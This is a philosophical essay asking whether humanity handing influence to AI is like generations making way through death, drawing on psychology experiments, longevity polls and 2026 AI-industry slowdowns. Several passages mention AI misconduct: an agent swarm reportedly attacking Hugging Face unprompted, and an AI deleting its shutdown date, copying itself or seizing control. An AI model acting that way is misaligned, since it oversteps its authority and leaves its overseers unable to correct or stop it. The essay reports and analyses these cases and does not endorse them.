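The fate of the other great apes is good evidence that intelligence brings power, but the evidence within our own species is much less clear. The cleverest physicists have seldom commanded armies, because power also depends on official positions, property and the cooperation of other people. A superintelligence might be far better than a physicist at getting around these obstacles if it tried, but whether it tried would depend on how its developers had built it. The premise that intelligence brings power doesn't account for how the AI was built.

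Sutton calls the four claims "clear and sure to happen". Someone who gave each claim an independent 80 per cent chance would give all four together only a 41 per cent chance. The forecast that researchers won't stop shows that the claims aren't really independent, so the figure only illustrates how quickly modest doubts add up. Sutton's conclusion also covers augmented humans as well as AI. If people now alive became those augmented humans, they would have kept their influence and perhaps gained some.

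Sutton told Patel that the outcome could be good or bad, and that people should want change to be voluntary rather than imposed. The second remark is hard to reconcile with his view that succession is inevitable, because if it is coming anyway, people can at most choose its timing or manner. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls humanity's passage through the arrival of powerful AI inevitable, but describes the belief that doom is inevitable as false and self-fulfilling. Sutton's argument blurs this distinction. Powerful AI could arrive without taking over human influence, and people who are convinced that they cannot coordinate are unlikely to try.

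### Did earlier generations choose their future?

Garfinkel instead questions whether humanity has ever had the control people fear losing. He points out that over the past ten thousand years, nobody decided that farming would increasingly replace hunting and gathering, or that complex states, widespread slavery and more disease would follow. People had reasons for planting grain, but they did not choose the kind of society that resulted. He thinks no generation really chooses the future while competition is strong or there is much random drift. If so, "losing control of our future" is an odd description of what AI might do.

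*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that it is always relative to who has it and at what level. A Neolithic farmer had no control over the rise of states, but he still had influence, because he could argue with his neighbours about where to dig a ditch and see it dug. One of the clearer worries Garfinkel lists is that even the most powerful humans could have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them. He compares this with the film *The Matrix*, whose characters may have only slightly less control over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had, but far less over their own lives.

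His point therefore weakens the contrast between death and AI without removing it. It is a reason to doubt that people would steer the future well, or at all, by keeping AI out, since competition among humans would still pressure them as it did before. But they would lose the smaller powers that earlier generations had if they handed influence to AI.

Farming spread over thousands of years among people who mostly never met, and none of them could have foreseen the results. The heads of the leading AI companies, by contrast, know one another and publish essays about what may go wrong. One reply to Garfinkel suggested that humanity could lose the potential to control its future even if it had never had actual control. Another described the transition to AI as possibly the first and last opportunity to take control. That is a much bolder claim, since it assumes that AI will take control one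 way or the other and that people can still shape how. In either case, Garfinkel cautions that missing such an opportunity is bad only if the generation that seized it would have chosen a better future than the default one.

### Slowing down in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This is some evidence that the leading companies have limited choice, because it is what one would expect if stopping alone would put a company at too great a disadvantage.

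By August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought that the most advanced development looked half paused, although there was no formal agreement to slow down. He compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down behind a safety car. In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, using a phrase he linked to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to.

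Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to bringing in evaluators, which it could do alone. The evaluators matter for the other two steps because rivals willing to hold back need a way to check that everyone else is holding back too.

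According to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese business report, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most powerful models in September to work on safety, and later said publicly that it had lost real competitive ground as a result. It also reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. President Trump said that the United States would not slow down.

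The companies went further in the autumn. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that on 30 November Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026), the delay was at least six weeks, and Amodei said that no safety incident had caused it. Smaller research projects continued, so the company will make up some of the lost time. On the same day, OpenAI proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may surpass human intelligence, to be raised only as safety methods improve. Yicai reports that OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it and have humans lose control over the future.

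These pauses show that a leading company has some room to slow down despite competition. Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for its delay. Its shares rose 16 per cent that day, though UA.News mentions other good news for the company at the time. But the pauses lasted weeks, and only companies near the front took them. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He wants binding laws because a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public.

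Joint action faces some ordinary obstacles. Competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking antitrust law, and UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, doesn't agree that the industry needs to slow down. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to set a good example along the way, and that this induces others to race too.

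Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This implies that Anthropic is able to stop, so "infeasible" must mean that others would carry on. His proposed laws are meant to address this coordination problem.

The year is also difficult to use as evidence because a company may slow down so that it can hand over influence more safely later, and most of these measures concern safety rather than who should be in charge. OpenAI's statements address the question more directly. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* describes how the company moved from the goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher to talk of a "tandem" of humans and machines. OpenAI's leaders also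 called for an international body that could slow the most advanced development if necessary. The company could change its aim again, but it doesn't describe the handover as something that will happen to it.

### Who may give influence away?

If people can avoid AI succession only by acting together, allowing it is also a decision about other people's influence. A woman may give up her own influence by no longer voting, or by doing whatever an AI adviser recommends, but nobody thinks this entitles her to give up her neighbour's vote.

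Her children raise a harder problem. One critic of Barnett's comparison relied mainly on the genes and culture people share with later generations, but added that even if this point failed, the living would still have obligations inherited from the past and owed to the future. Through contracts and rules of inheritance, the living already extend their concern beyond their own lifetimes, and they are in a kind of moral trade with the generations that follow. On this view, they have no right to trade away the next generation's influence to AI systems. The critic thinks people owe much less to the very distant future, because they generally aren't borrowing from or coordinating with anyone who will live then.

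The idea of a trade is the shakiest part, since people who don't exist yet can't agree to terms. Even if we owe them something, it isn't obvious that we owe them influence. French law reserves part of an estate for the children, while English law leaves parents fairly free to give their money to somebody else. But heirs who receive no money can still earn some and campaign to change the law, whereas without influence they would have no means of undoing the decision that deprived them of it.

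Mortality strengthens the critic's case. Without a handover to AI, today's adults would hold their influence only until they died, and most of it would then pass to people who are now children or not yet born. Today's adults are a little like someone who has the right to live in a house for life but not to choose who gets it next. Barnett could reply that this assumes what he disputes, that the influence ought to pass to humans. He would be right about people who don't yet exist, but not about the roughly two billion children already alive, who would be the first to lose their inheritance.

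Refusing AI would bind the next generation too, and might deprive it of cures for diseases. That generation could reverse the refusal later, whereas a complete handover might be impossible to reverse. This is a reason to prefer waiting when in doubt, but not a decisive one, because deaths from those diseases in the meantime would also be irreversible. Requiring everybody's consent would be too strict, since any one person could then veto either AI or a ban on it. It is more reasonable to require that those who would lose influence have a real say beforehand and some way of taking that influence back.

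Very few people currently have a say in whether to hand influence to AI, as the heads of AI companies themselves admit. Altman worries that a handful of companies or people will end up controlling AI and leave everyone else without a voice, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). In a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes, Amodei names AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, and admits that this is awkward for the head of one to say. Sutton was more relaxed when Patel pressed him on handing power to systems that people don't fully understand. He answered that most people have never had much influence over who controls atom bombs or nation states. This is true, but having little influence is a poor reason for losing the rest of it. His answer also fits poorly with his claim that succession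 is inevitable, because if a few people control how AI develops, fewer people have to agree in order to change course.

Everyone loses their influence when they die, however powerful they are. AI succession would probably begin with the powerless, and the people best placed to prevent it might be the last to be affected. A chief executive who hands his firm's decisions to AI systems still owns his shares, but the clerk whose work they take over may own none. She has about as little choice in this as in dying, but other people made this decision and could still reverse it.

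## Does being unavoidable make a loss right, or only easier to accept?

The objection from mortality also assumes that people accept generational succession because death forces it on them. That would explain why they accept it, but it wouldn't show whether they are right to. Someone who calls a loss unavoidable may mean that nobody is to blame for it, that resisting it is pointless, or that everybody suffers it alike. They may also have stopped noticing how bad it is.

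### Blame, futility, equality and bias

Suppose a late frost kills all the cherry blossom in a valley, and the growers could not have prevented it. Nobody is to blame, but the crop is lost just as it would be if a neighbour had poisoned the trees. Staying up all night in the orchards would have been pointless, but that is no reason to be pleased about the frost. The loss may be easier to accept because every orchard froze, so no grower has to watch another sell a full crop, and because by summer some growers may have persuaded themselves that cherries were never worth the trouble.

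Nobody can blame a generation for giving up influence it had no way of keeping, just as nobody can blame growers for losing a crop to frost. Resisting death has also been pointless, and a man who spent his life fighting old age in 1800 would have wasted it. These facts affect what people should do and what they can be blamed for, but they don't make the man's death any better for him.

Equality affects how bad a loss is. If only the poor died of old age, the world would contain an injustice that ours lacks. (Ours is not perfectly fair either, as the richest 1 per cent of American men live about fifteen years longer than the poorest 1 per cent.) But a loss that everyone shares is still a loss. If everyone went blind tomorrow, nobody would be worse off than their neighbours, but it would still be a disaster.

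Bias in how people judge an unavoidable loss limits what we can learn from their calm about it, but doesn't change the loss itself. Successionists rely on that calm when they compare AI with the next generation. If people are calm only because they have had to be, their calm is weak evidence that generational succession is harmless.

### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) as his model of adaptive preferences, which change to fit what seems attainable without the person intending the change or usually noticing it. The change relieves the frustration of wanting something out of reach. Elster used this idea to criticize utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. If the fox thinks the grapes are sour anyway, such a utilitarian has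 no objection to shutting her out of the vineyard.

Elster contrasted adaptive preferences with "character planning", in which people deliberately shape their own desires. A Stoic who trains himself to want only what is in his power knows what he is doing and can say what he has given up. Adaptive preferences usually involve thinking less of what is out of reach, while character planning usually involves learning to make more of what is within reach. A fox who planned her character would still think the grapes she can't reach are delicious, but she would learn to like blackberries.

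People seem to make peace with death in both ways. Someone who declares that a long life would be boring, and that the old only get in the way, sounds like Aesop's fox calling the grapes sour. Someone who would gladly have had more time, but takes pleasure in a granddaughter's career, sounds more like the Stoic. We can't be sure from what they say which kind of acceptance theirs is, because a very long life might really be boring. Elster's safeguard was that if people are free to do something other than what they want to do, necessity can't have shaped the want. Nobody is yet free to go on living indefinitely, so this test can't rule out that necessity shaped their acceptance of death.

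The fox may also be wrong about what she can reach. *Overly convenient clusters*, a forum essay on the fable, warns that this kind of comfort tempts people to conclude that the grapes were out of reach, when a ladder might have been enough. People who have made peace with ageing may be too quick to dismiss research on it, and people who have made peace with AI succession may be too quick to agree with Sutton that it is inevitable.

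### An example of the avoidability test

The avoidability test asks whether someone would still accept a loss they could avoid. The test is fair only if everything else stays the same and avoiding the loss doesn't put much of a burden on anyone.

Suppose a seventy-year-old violin maker with arthritis hands her workshop over to her daughter and tells everyone she is glad. Then suppose a cheap, safe injection would give her another thirty years of good hands. If she would still leave, she had reasons besides the arthritis. If she would take the injection and keep the workshop to herself, she accepted leaving because she had to. But she might also take the injection, stay at her bench and make her daughter a partner. In that case she welcomed her daughter into the workshop for its own sake, but accepted leaving it herself only because she had to.

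Many people probably want their children to have a share of influence, and would want it even if nobody died, but would rather not leave. If so, the premise that people accept generational succession because death forces it on them is largely true of their own departure, but mostly not of sharing influence with their children.

If the violin maker would keep the workshop once a cure existed, that doesn't prove her earlier acceptance was irrational. She may have known she was losing work she loved and decided not to spend her remaining years raging about it. That was sensible while her hands were failing, and a cure would call for a new decision. Her judgement would be suspect only if she had persuaded herself that violin making was a poor trade and then changed her mind on the day of the injection. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr's prayer asks for serenity to accept what one cannot change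 and courage to change what one can, so anyone who lives by it will fail the avoidability test deliberately.

Passing the test isn't conclusive either, because the injection doesn't exist and the violin maker may still be consoling herself with her answer.

### Elections, speed limits and smoking bans

Psychologists have varied how likely or certain some losses seemed, though these losses were smaller than death. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested whether people find an outcome more desirable when it looks more likely. In the week before the 2000 US presidential election, they surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, in a shopping mall and at Stanford University. Participants each read that experts with an excellent record expected one of five results, ranging from a 51–43 victory for Al Gore to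 a 51–43 victory for George W. Bush. They then rated on a nine-point scale how desirable a win for each candidate would be.

Republicans rated both Bush and Gore higher when they looked more likely to win, even though they had wanted Gore to lose. Democrats also thought less of a Gore presidency when it seemed less likely. They warmed to Bush as his chances rose, but this effect was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). People without a party showed no clear shift, perhaps because they cared less who won.

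In a second experiment, 203 Stanford students each read that there was a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance that tuition fees would rise or fall over the next three years, by a very large or a small amount. The students minded a large rise less when it was more likely, and liked a large cut less when it was less likely. The odds made no difference to how they felt about small changes. Rationalising made bad news easier to accept, but the students still preferred cuts to rises, and in the election survey people's party mattered far more than the forecast.

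People sometimes resent a loss more when somebody imposes it on them, which psychologists call reactance. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, suspected that this reaction depends on whether the loss is certain. They told 76 undergraduates that experts recommended lower speed limits in cities. Some students read nothing more, some read that the lower limits would definitely come into force, and some read that officials still had to vote on them but would probably approve. Compared with the students who had read only the recommendation, those who thought the limits were certain liked them more (p = 0.04), and those who thought they were only probable liked them less (p = 0.06). Students who drove a lot accounted for both effects.

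The second study asked 258 Americans how much it mattered to them to use a phone while driving. Those who read that a ban in the United States was certain cared less about using one than those who read about a ban in India. Those who read that a ban at home was only likely cared more than the India group. Whether the ban's chance of failing was quite small or reasonable made no clear difference, so even a small chance that the ban would fail was apparently enough to make people value what they might lose more highly.

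This doesn't fully fit the earlier experiments, in which an 80 per cent chance of higher fees made students more accepting. Drivers were used to choosing whether to pick up the phone, while students had never been free to set their fees, which may be why only the drivers objected. Nobody has tested this explanation on the two cases together.

Death is virtually certain for everyone now alive, but AI succession is not. If people's reactions to speed limits carry over, they will accept being succeeded by their children and resent being succeeded by AI, even if the two losses are equally bad. This supports the premise that people accept generational succession because it is forced on them. But it also gives us reason to doubt that resentment of AI is a reliable guide, because reactance can make a loss seem worse than it is, just as rationalising can make it seem better. Telling people that AI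 succession is inevitable may therefore make them like it more, whether or not the forecast is true.

The comparison is limited because losing most human influence is a much larger loss than having to drive more slowly. Laurin and colleagues themselves doubted that people would rationalise every restriction that was certain to take effect. They thought that if the American government suddenly announced that the state would arrange all marriages, people might find the policy too abhorrent to rationalise.

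### When a change takes effect

People's feelings can shift again once an expected change arrives. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, compared attitudes just before and just after three changes took effect. One was San Francisco's restriction on the sale of plastic water bottles. Laurin surveyed 29 residents the day before it began and 50 in the following week, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. The later group viewed the restriction more favorably, but these were small groups of different people, so the result could easily be a fluke.

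In her second, larger study, Laurin asked Ontario smokers how much of their smoking they did in parks and on restaurant patios, where the province was about to ban it. She asked 127 of them again two days before the ban and the other 121 two days after. Those asked before the ban gave much the same answer as they had the first time, but those asked afterwards reported that they had smoked less in these places than they had originally said. They had apparently adjusted their memories so that the ban would seem a smaller loss.

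Laurin preregistered her third study, publishing her analysis plan in advance. She surveyed 621 Americans in December 2016, in the week before Donald Trump's inauguration, and in the three days after it. After the inauguration, nearly twice as many had become more positive about his presidency as had become more negative. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that the shift also appeared among people who had preferred another candidate.

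People may also reasonably like a change more because it turned out better than they feared. According to Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, Laurin addressed this by asking people whether they had recently learned anything that changed their opinion of Trump. People who said they hadn't also came to like him more, as did those who thought he had handled the inauguration badly. She attributes the shift to the presidency feeling more real, though it is hard to rule out the effect of the goodwill that any new president gets for a few days.

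Direct replications of these three papers are hard to find, and the evidence from related work is mixed. FORRT's database entry *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification* records that preregistered experiments in Japan, published in 2026, failed to reproduce a 2005 finding by Kay and others about how people respond when their society seems under threat. In *Turning Restriction Into Change*, an experiment on a compulsory environmental scheme, compulsion did not significantly increase reactance. By contrast, *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* describes earlier research on same-sex marriage in the United States and Europe, which found that attitudes to gay people were already improving before it became legal but improved much faster afterwards. People may have been rationalising the new law, or they may have met married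 gay couples and found nothing to object to.

So rationalisation is probably real, but the experiments don't show that it is strong enough to produce humanity's acceptance of death. They are more useful as a warning about the future. Laurin thinks opinion polls overstate how much opposition a new policy will meet once it is in force. If people lose their influence to AI gradually, they may well mind each step less after it has happened than before. Their later contentment would then be poor evidence that the step was good.

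### Do people want much longer lives?

Pollsters have put something like the avoidability test to many people. In 2013, the Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults whether they would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120. Fifty-six per cent said no and 38 per cent said yes, though about two thirds thought most other people would say yes. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years, about eleven years longer than American life expectancy at the time. Interest in longevity research has grown a lot since then, but the lifespan people want has hardly changed. When Pew asked Americans in 2025 how long they would like to live, the average answer was 91, and about three in ten wanted to reach 100.

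The answers depend heavily on whether respondents are promised good health. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, found that 74 per cent of respondents wanted to live to 120 or longer if good health was guaranteed, but only 57 per cent if it wasn't. Even the lower figure is well above Pew's, perhaps because people who fill in online surveys about ageing are unusually keen on the subject. For *Who Wants to Live Forever?* (2021), the psychologists Michael Barnett (not the Matthew Barnett of the succession argument) and Jessica Helphrey asked 911 people whether they would use a treatment that let them live forever. A third would, 42 per cent would not, and the rest were unsure.

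These answers suggest that many people would accept death at about the usual age even if they could avoid it, but they are hard to take at face value because the respondents were all turning down something they couldn't have. People who disparage what they can't have would answer the same way. Pew's respondents also wanted something different from what they thought others wanted, which suggests that some of them gave the answer that seemed modest or mature. Others may have been thinking of society, since 51 per cent expected life-extending treatments to be bad for it. The questions also didn't cover influence, and someone who wants to live to 150 might still want to retire at 65.

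### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias, which is a preference for something merely because it is how things are now. When someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, we ask them whether it would also be bad to decrease it. Anyone who says yes needs to explain why the present amount happens to be about right. If they can't, we have reason to suspect the bias. Researchers who repeated the first experiments on status quo bias found it again in three of four scenarios. Bostrom and Ord's main example was intelligence, but the test applies just as easily to the length of life.

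Someone who thinks it would be bad if people lived to 160, because the old would not make way, almost certainly doesn't think it would be better if they died at 40 and made way sooner. They therefore have to explain why about 80 is best, even though the typical lifespan has changed. Adults in rich countries now replace each other much more slowly than in Jefferson's calculation, but hardly anybody wants to go back to the faster turnover.

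Bostrom and Ord added a second version for people who worry about the harm change can do. Applied to lifespan, it starts with pollution that is about to take twenty years off everyone's life, so doctors introduce a drug that slows ageing just enough to make up for it. Decades later the pollution clears. Should people then stop taking the drug so that their lives don't become twenty years longer than lives are today? If that seems absurd, it is hard to argue that the extra twenty years would be bad in themselves, and there is a case for the drug even without the pollution.

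The main objection is that the present length of life may be about right, because people have arranged schooling, careers, pensions and inheritance around lives of about eighty years, and evolution has fitted the stages of life to one another. Bostrom and Ord accept reasons of this kind. Their test only shifts the burden of proof, and showing that longer lives would wreck these arrangements would meet that burden. The reply is that arrangements can change, as they did when lives lengthened in the past, though a jump to several centuries would be far larger than any before.

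Some philosophers deny that preferring what exists is always a bias. G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep an existing valuable thing, such as an old college, even if they could replace it with something slightly better. His argument gives little support to someone defending eighty-year lives, because people cherish one another rather than a particular lifespan. If existing valuable things are worth keeping, existing people surely are too. Cohen's argument is then a reason against treating anyone as replaceable, whether by children or by machines.

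### Wanting to live and wanting control

In a May 2024 essay, the blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the fear of AI doom is rooted in transhumanist opposition to death. Every generation so far has had to die and leave the world to its children and students, who took it in directions the old could neither imagine nor control. Nostalgebraist suspects that people who hope never to die also hope never to have to make peace with a future that belongs to others, and calls this a desire to "strangle posterity".

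This is partly right as history. *Varieties of Doom* describes LessWrong, a forum where much of the early worry about AI developed, as driven by the quest to defeat death. But people can worry about AI without sharing that quest. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, which criticises Torres for treating several movements as a single ideology, notes that it isn't uncommon for effective altruists (people who use evidence to try to do the most good they can) to worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism.

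Andy McKenzie's LessWrong reply to Nostalgebraist, *Being against involuntary death and being open to change are compatible* (2024), makes four points of very unequal strength. He observes that past generations did not all expect to die in Nostalgebraist's sense, because many people believed in an afterlife. This misses the point, since a medieval farmer who expected to go to heaven still expected to leave his fields to his sons. McKenzie also finds writers such as Francis Bacon and Benjamin Franklin very relatable, and infers that future humans won't be so strange to us either. But a modern reader's sympathy for Franklin doesn't show what he would have thought of modern readers.

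McKenzie's more important claim is that culture can change without people dying. He cites gay marriage, civil rights and environmentalism as cases in which living people changed their minds. Gay rights is a good example but an unrepresentative one, because it was the striking exception in Kiley and Vaisey's surveys. McKenzie also expects future medicine to treat the loss of mental flexibility that some people suffer in old age. One reader of his post added that people with more time ahead of them have more reason to explore new ideas, because they can use what they find for longer. Another objected that companies grow slow and conservative with age even though they have no bodies to wear out.

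His remaining point is that our children are human beings and AIs are not. He thinks earlier generations would almost certainly have fought a plan to let all humans, including their own children, die and be replaced by machines. That is probably true, but it doesn't depend on mortality, since a parent who has fully accepted dying can still object to such a plan.

McKenzie seems right that the attitudes are compatible. Wanting to stay alive, wanting a share of influence, and wanting to decide what one's successors will be like are three different desires. Only the last could strangle posterity, and Nostalgebraist needs a further argument to show that a dislike of dying leads to it. Every previous generation accepted its loss of control, but this doesn't help Nostalgebraist, because those generations had no alternative and their acceptance doesn't show what people ought to do when they have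 one. McKenzie, however, defends only the attitudes of individuals, and a society of open-minded people who never died could still run out of room for newcomers.

### Why AI succession appeals to some of the people who build it

Nostalgebraist explains why some people fear AI succession, and *The Memetics of AI Successionism* explains why others welcome it. Kulveit argues there that ideologies spread partly because they relieve mental discomfort, whether or not they are true. Most people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, yet they continue to make it more powerful. This is uncomfortable because almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. An ideology in which AI is humanity's worthy heir relieves that discomfort by casting the builder as a kind of parent or liberator.

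People who don't build AI can feel some of the same pressure. Kulveit describes a sort of grief in advance at becoming obsolete, as machines outdo the skills and achievements that people value in themselves. It hurts less if people see the machines as our children, or believe that humans were never much good. People may also want to be on the winning side of history, or be used to expecting technology to make life better, which has been a fairly reliable expectation for the last few centuries. Kulveit expects the tension to be strongest among people socially closest to AI development, and to grow as very capable AI comes nearer. He acknowledges that successionism is one of the less common ways of resolving it. More often, people tell themselves that the risk is small, or that it is better for the good guys to build AI first.

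Kulveit's account relies on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with one's actions. This is one of the best-known ideas in social psychology, but the evidence for it is less solid than its fame suggests. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses a failed attempt by many laboratories to reproduce one of its classic experiments. Kulveit also offers no survey of AI developers, so his account is a plausible hypothesis about them.

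Even a correct explanation of why people hold a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. A patient may believe her tumour is harmless because she longs for it to be, and she may still be right, so someone has to examine the tumour to find out. Kulveit thinks successionist ideologies are false and dangerous, but he sets their truth aside in the main essay and argues against them in an appendix. He writes there, for example, that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that a much wiser humanity choosing to hand it over after reflection would be very different from humanity drifting into it. The strength of these arguments doesn't depend on whether successionism is comforting.

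One commenter complained that psychologising opponents before answering them is bad form, and that much the same essay could be written about the AI safety movement. Kulveit replied that he had partly similar concerns about the ideology of doom. The complaint is fair, because fear of AI also gives people a heroic role, and reactance may add to that fear. But explaining a belief psychologically has one legitimate use, which is to reduce the weight of testimony. If AI researchers find it comforting to believe in a worthy successor, the fact that some of them do gives others little reason to believe in one, just as humanity's long acceptance of death gives little reason to think death is good.

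Not everyone in the industry who expects AI succession has talked himself into liking it, as the man at the AI company in Teslo's account shows.

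## Which reasons for making way would remain if nobody had to die?

If people stopped ageing, they could still die in accidents or wars, but old age would no longer remove anyone from a job, a house or an electoral roll. Nobody would be forced to make way for the young by ageing, but people also give other reasons for doing so. They think that everyone should have a turn, that those who must live with a decision should make it, and that newcomers bring fresh ideas. They also love their children, and much of what they do would seem pointless to them if nobody came after them.

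Some of these reasons depend on death more than others. Those that would remain without it might be reasons for the old to leave (exit) or only to let the young in (admission), and they might or might not apply to AI as well as to children.

### Taking turns

Our parents' generation made way for us, so it seems fair that we make way for our children. Leon Kass, a physician who later chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, gave a version of this argument in *L’Chaim and Its Limits* (First Things, 2001). He describes each generation as taking a place that an earlier one left and eventually leaving it to the next, and he concludes that "we must wither and give ground".

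Taking turns is a sensible rule when a good is scarce and people can't share it, such as the headship of a school. The rule would matter more if nobody died, because death now ends every turn sooner or later. But it requires people to give up a position, not their lives. A head teacher who steps down after ten years has had her turn, and her successor gains nothing more if she also dies. The philosopher John Harris, who defended life-extending treatment, argued that applying the rule to life itself would require a society to settle how long people may reasonably live and then make sure that nobody lived longer, which he called "generational cleansing".

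A lot of influence isn't scarce the way headships are. A newcomer can vote, publish or speak at a meeting while older people keep doing so, although each person then has a little less influence. In these cases, fairness requires only that newcomers be allowed to take part.

The man who replaces the head teacher will have to leave too, today because he will age, and in an ageless world because the rule that ended her turn would also end his. An AI system's turn might never have to end. Suppose each generation holds most influence for thirty years, so that ten generations have a turn in three centuries. If AI systems take over after the fourth generation and stay, the other six never get a turn.

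Developers often replace AI models within months, so a single model may have a very short turn. But its influence would then pass to another AI, and the six generations would still be waiting. A successionist could answer that humans have also kept influence to themselves for all of history. That would be unfair if AI systems had been waiting all that time, but none existed.

The bioethicist Richard Gibson (2023), in *Synthesizing Methuselah*, asks whether developers should make AI mortal. He means a conscious artificial general intelligence that matters morally as much as a person. Software doesn't decay as bodies do, and it can move to new hardware when the old wears out, so such a being could be ageless unless its designers chose otherwise. They could write an irreversible shutdown into its core code, to take effect on a certain date or after a certain number of operations.

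The best argument for giving an AI a shutdown date is that it guards against tyranny. Death has ended the rule of some of history's worst people, but it would not end the rule of an ageless AI that seized control. Gibson admits that a shutdown date is an imperfect safeguard, because the AI might delete it, copy itself or design a successor without one. Another argument concerns upkeep. If we owe an ageless AI electricity and repairs as we owe a starving person food, we owe them for as long as the AI lasts, which could be forever.

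Gibson objects that building mortality into an AI harms it more than an early death harms a person, who was going to die anyway. He thinks endless life is unlikely to be so dull or aimless that death would be a kindness, since nobody needs to design an AI that gets bored or puts things off, and an ageless AI that wanted to die might still be able to. He concludes that prudence favours making AI mortal but isn't enough to justify the harm, because the benefit would be mostly ours.

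The answer depends heavily on the AI's moral status. If the system has no interests, a shutdown date harms nobody, and prudence easily justifies setting one. If it does have interests, retirement is an alternative to the two options Gibson considers, endless life and a fixed death. An AI could hold a position for ten years and then go on existing without power over anyone, like the head teacher. A tyrannical AI would ignore the end of its term, just as it would delete its shutdown date, so either limit needs somebody outside the system who can enforce it. If AI has interests that count, fairness can support giving it a turn, provided somebody is able to end that turn.

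### Living with the results

Jefferson believed that the earth belongs to the living and that one generation had no right to bind the next with its debts and laws. He therefore worked out how quickly adults die, and proposed that debts and laws should lapse after nineteen years. Madison replied in 1790 that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, and that people who enjoy the improvements may owe something for them. He also feared that letting laws lapse all at once would leave property and government uncertain.

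Madison's reply limits Jefferson's principle but leaves its core, which is that people should govern themselves where they have to bear the consequences. Part of the principle's appeal depends on death. A woman of 85 who votes to borrow money over forty years won't live to repay it, and the young may reasonably resent that. If she didn't age, she probably would. Someone who is ageless at 300 can expect as many more years as someone who is ageless at 30, so both have the same stake in what happens next. Without death, the principle would no longer give the old a reason to leave, but it would support letting the young in just as strongly, because newcomers would still live under laws they had no part in making. The remedy is to reopen those laws, and the people who made them can take part.

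For AI, the principle counts against a complete handover for as long as there are people, because people would have to live with whatever AI systems decided. It's less clear that the AI systems would have to. If an AI system's policy led to a town being flooded, for example, operators could restore the system from a backup, but they couldn't undo the damage to the town.

In *Time Without Death*, a preprint on how human societies depend on mortality, Canhui Liu (2026) tested something similar with simple learning programs. In a game, one program decided whether to invest with another that could later exploit it. When moves were final, the programs learned to make and keep promises, and investment reached about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a program could take its move back, investment fell to about 0.05. This is hardly surprising, since a promise that anyone can undo without penalty is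 worthless among people too. The result is weak evidence about larger AI systems, which might well make commitments they couldn't undo. But it illustrates why people may hesitate to trust a decision-maker that can back out when they can't.

By the same principle, an AI that had its own interests and had to bear the consequences like everyone else would have a claim to a say, shared with the people affected.

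### Fresh eyes

In *The Human Condition* (1958), Hannah Arendt called the human capacity to begin something new "natality" and traced it to birth. Each newborn is someone who has never existed before and who may do something nobody expected. In an essay on education, she argued that adults should introduce children to a world older than they are without deciding in advance what the children will make of it. It isn't obvious that natality, which depends on births, also requires deaths.

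Her friend Hans Jonas connected the two in *The Burden and Blessing of Mortality* (1992). He argued that the old have found their answers and grown set in their ways, so the world needs a steady arrival of young people to keep producing anything new, and the young can keep arriving only if the old die. He also thought that an endless life would be bad for the person living it, because a mind has limited room for memories. Someone who lived forever would either lose their past, and with it their identity, or live in the past and have no real present.

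Kass took up the theme. Vogel (2006), in *Natural Law Judaism?*, reports that Kass regarded Jonas as his first real teacher in philosophical biology. Kass anticipates the reply that people who never died would have no need of posterity. He answers that the trouble comes from time as well as from the body. Most of us, he writes, "go to sleep long before our deaths". After enough years, little surprises us and injustice no longer makes us angry, however healthy we are.

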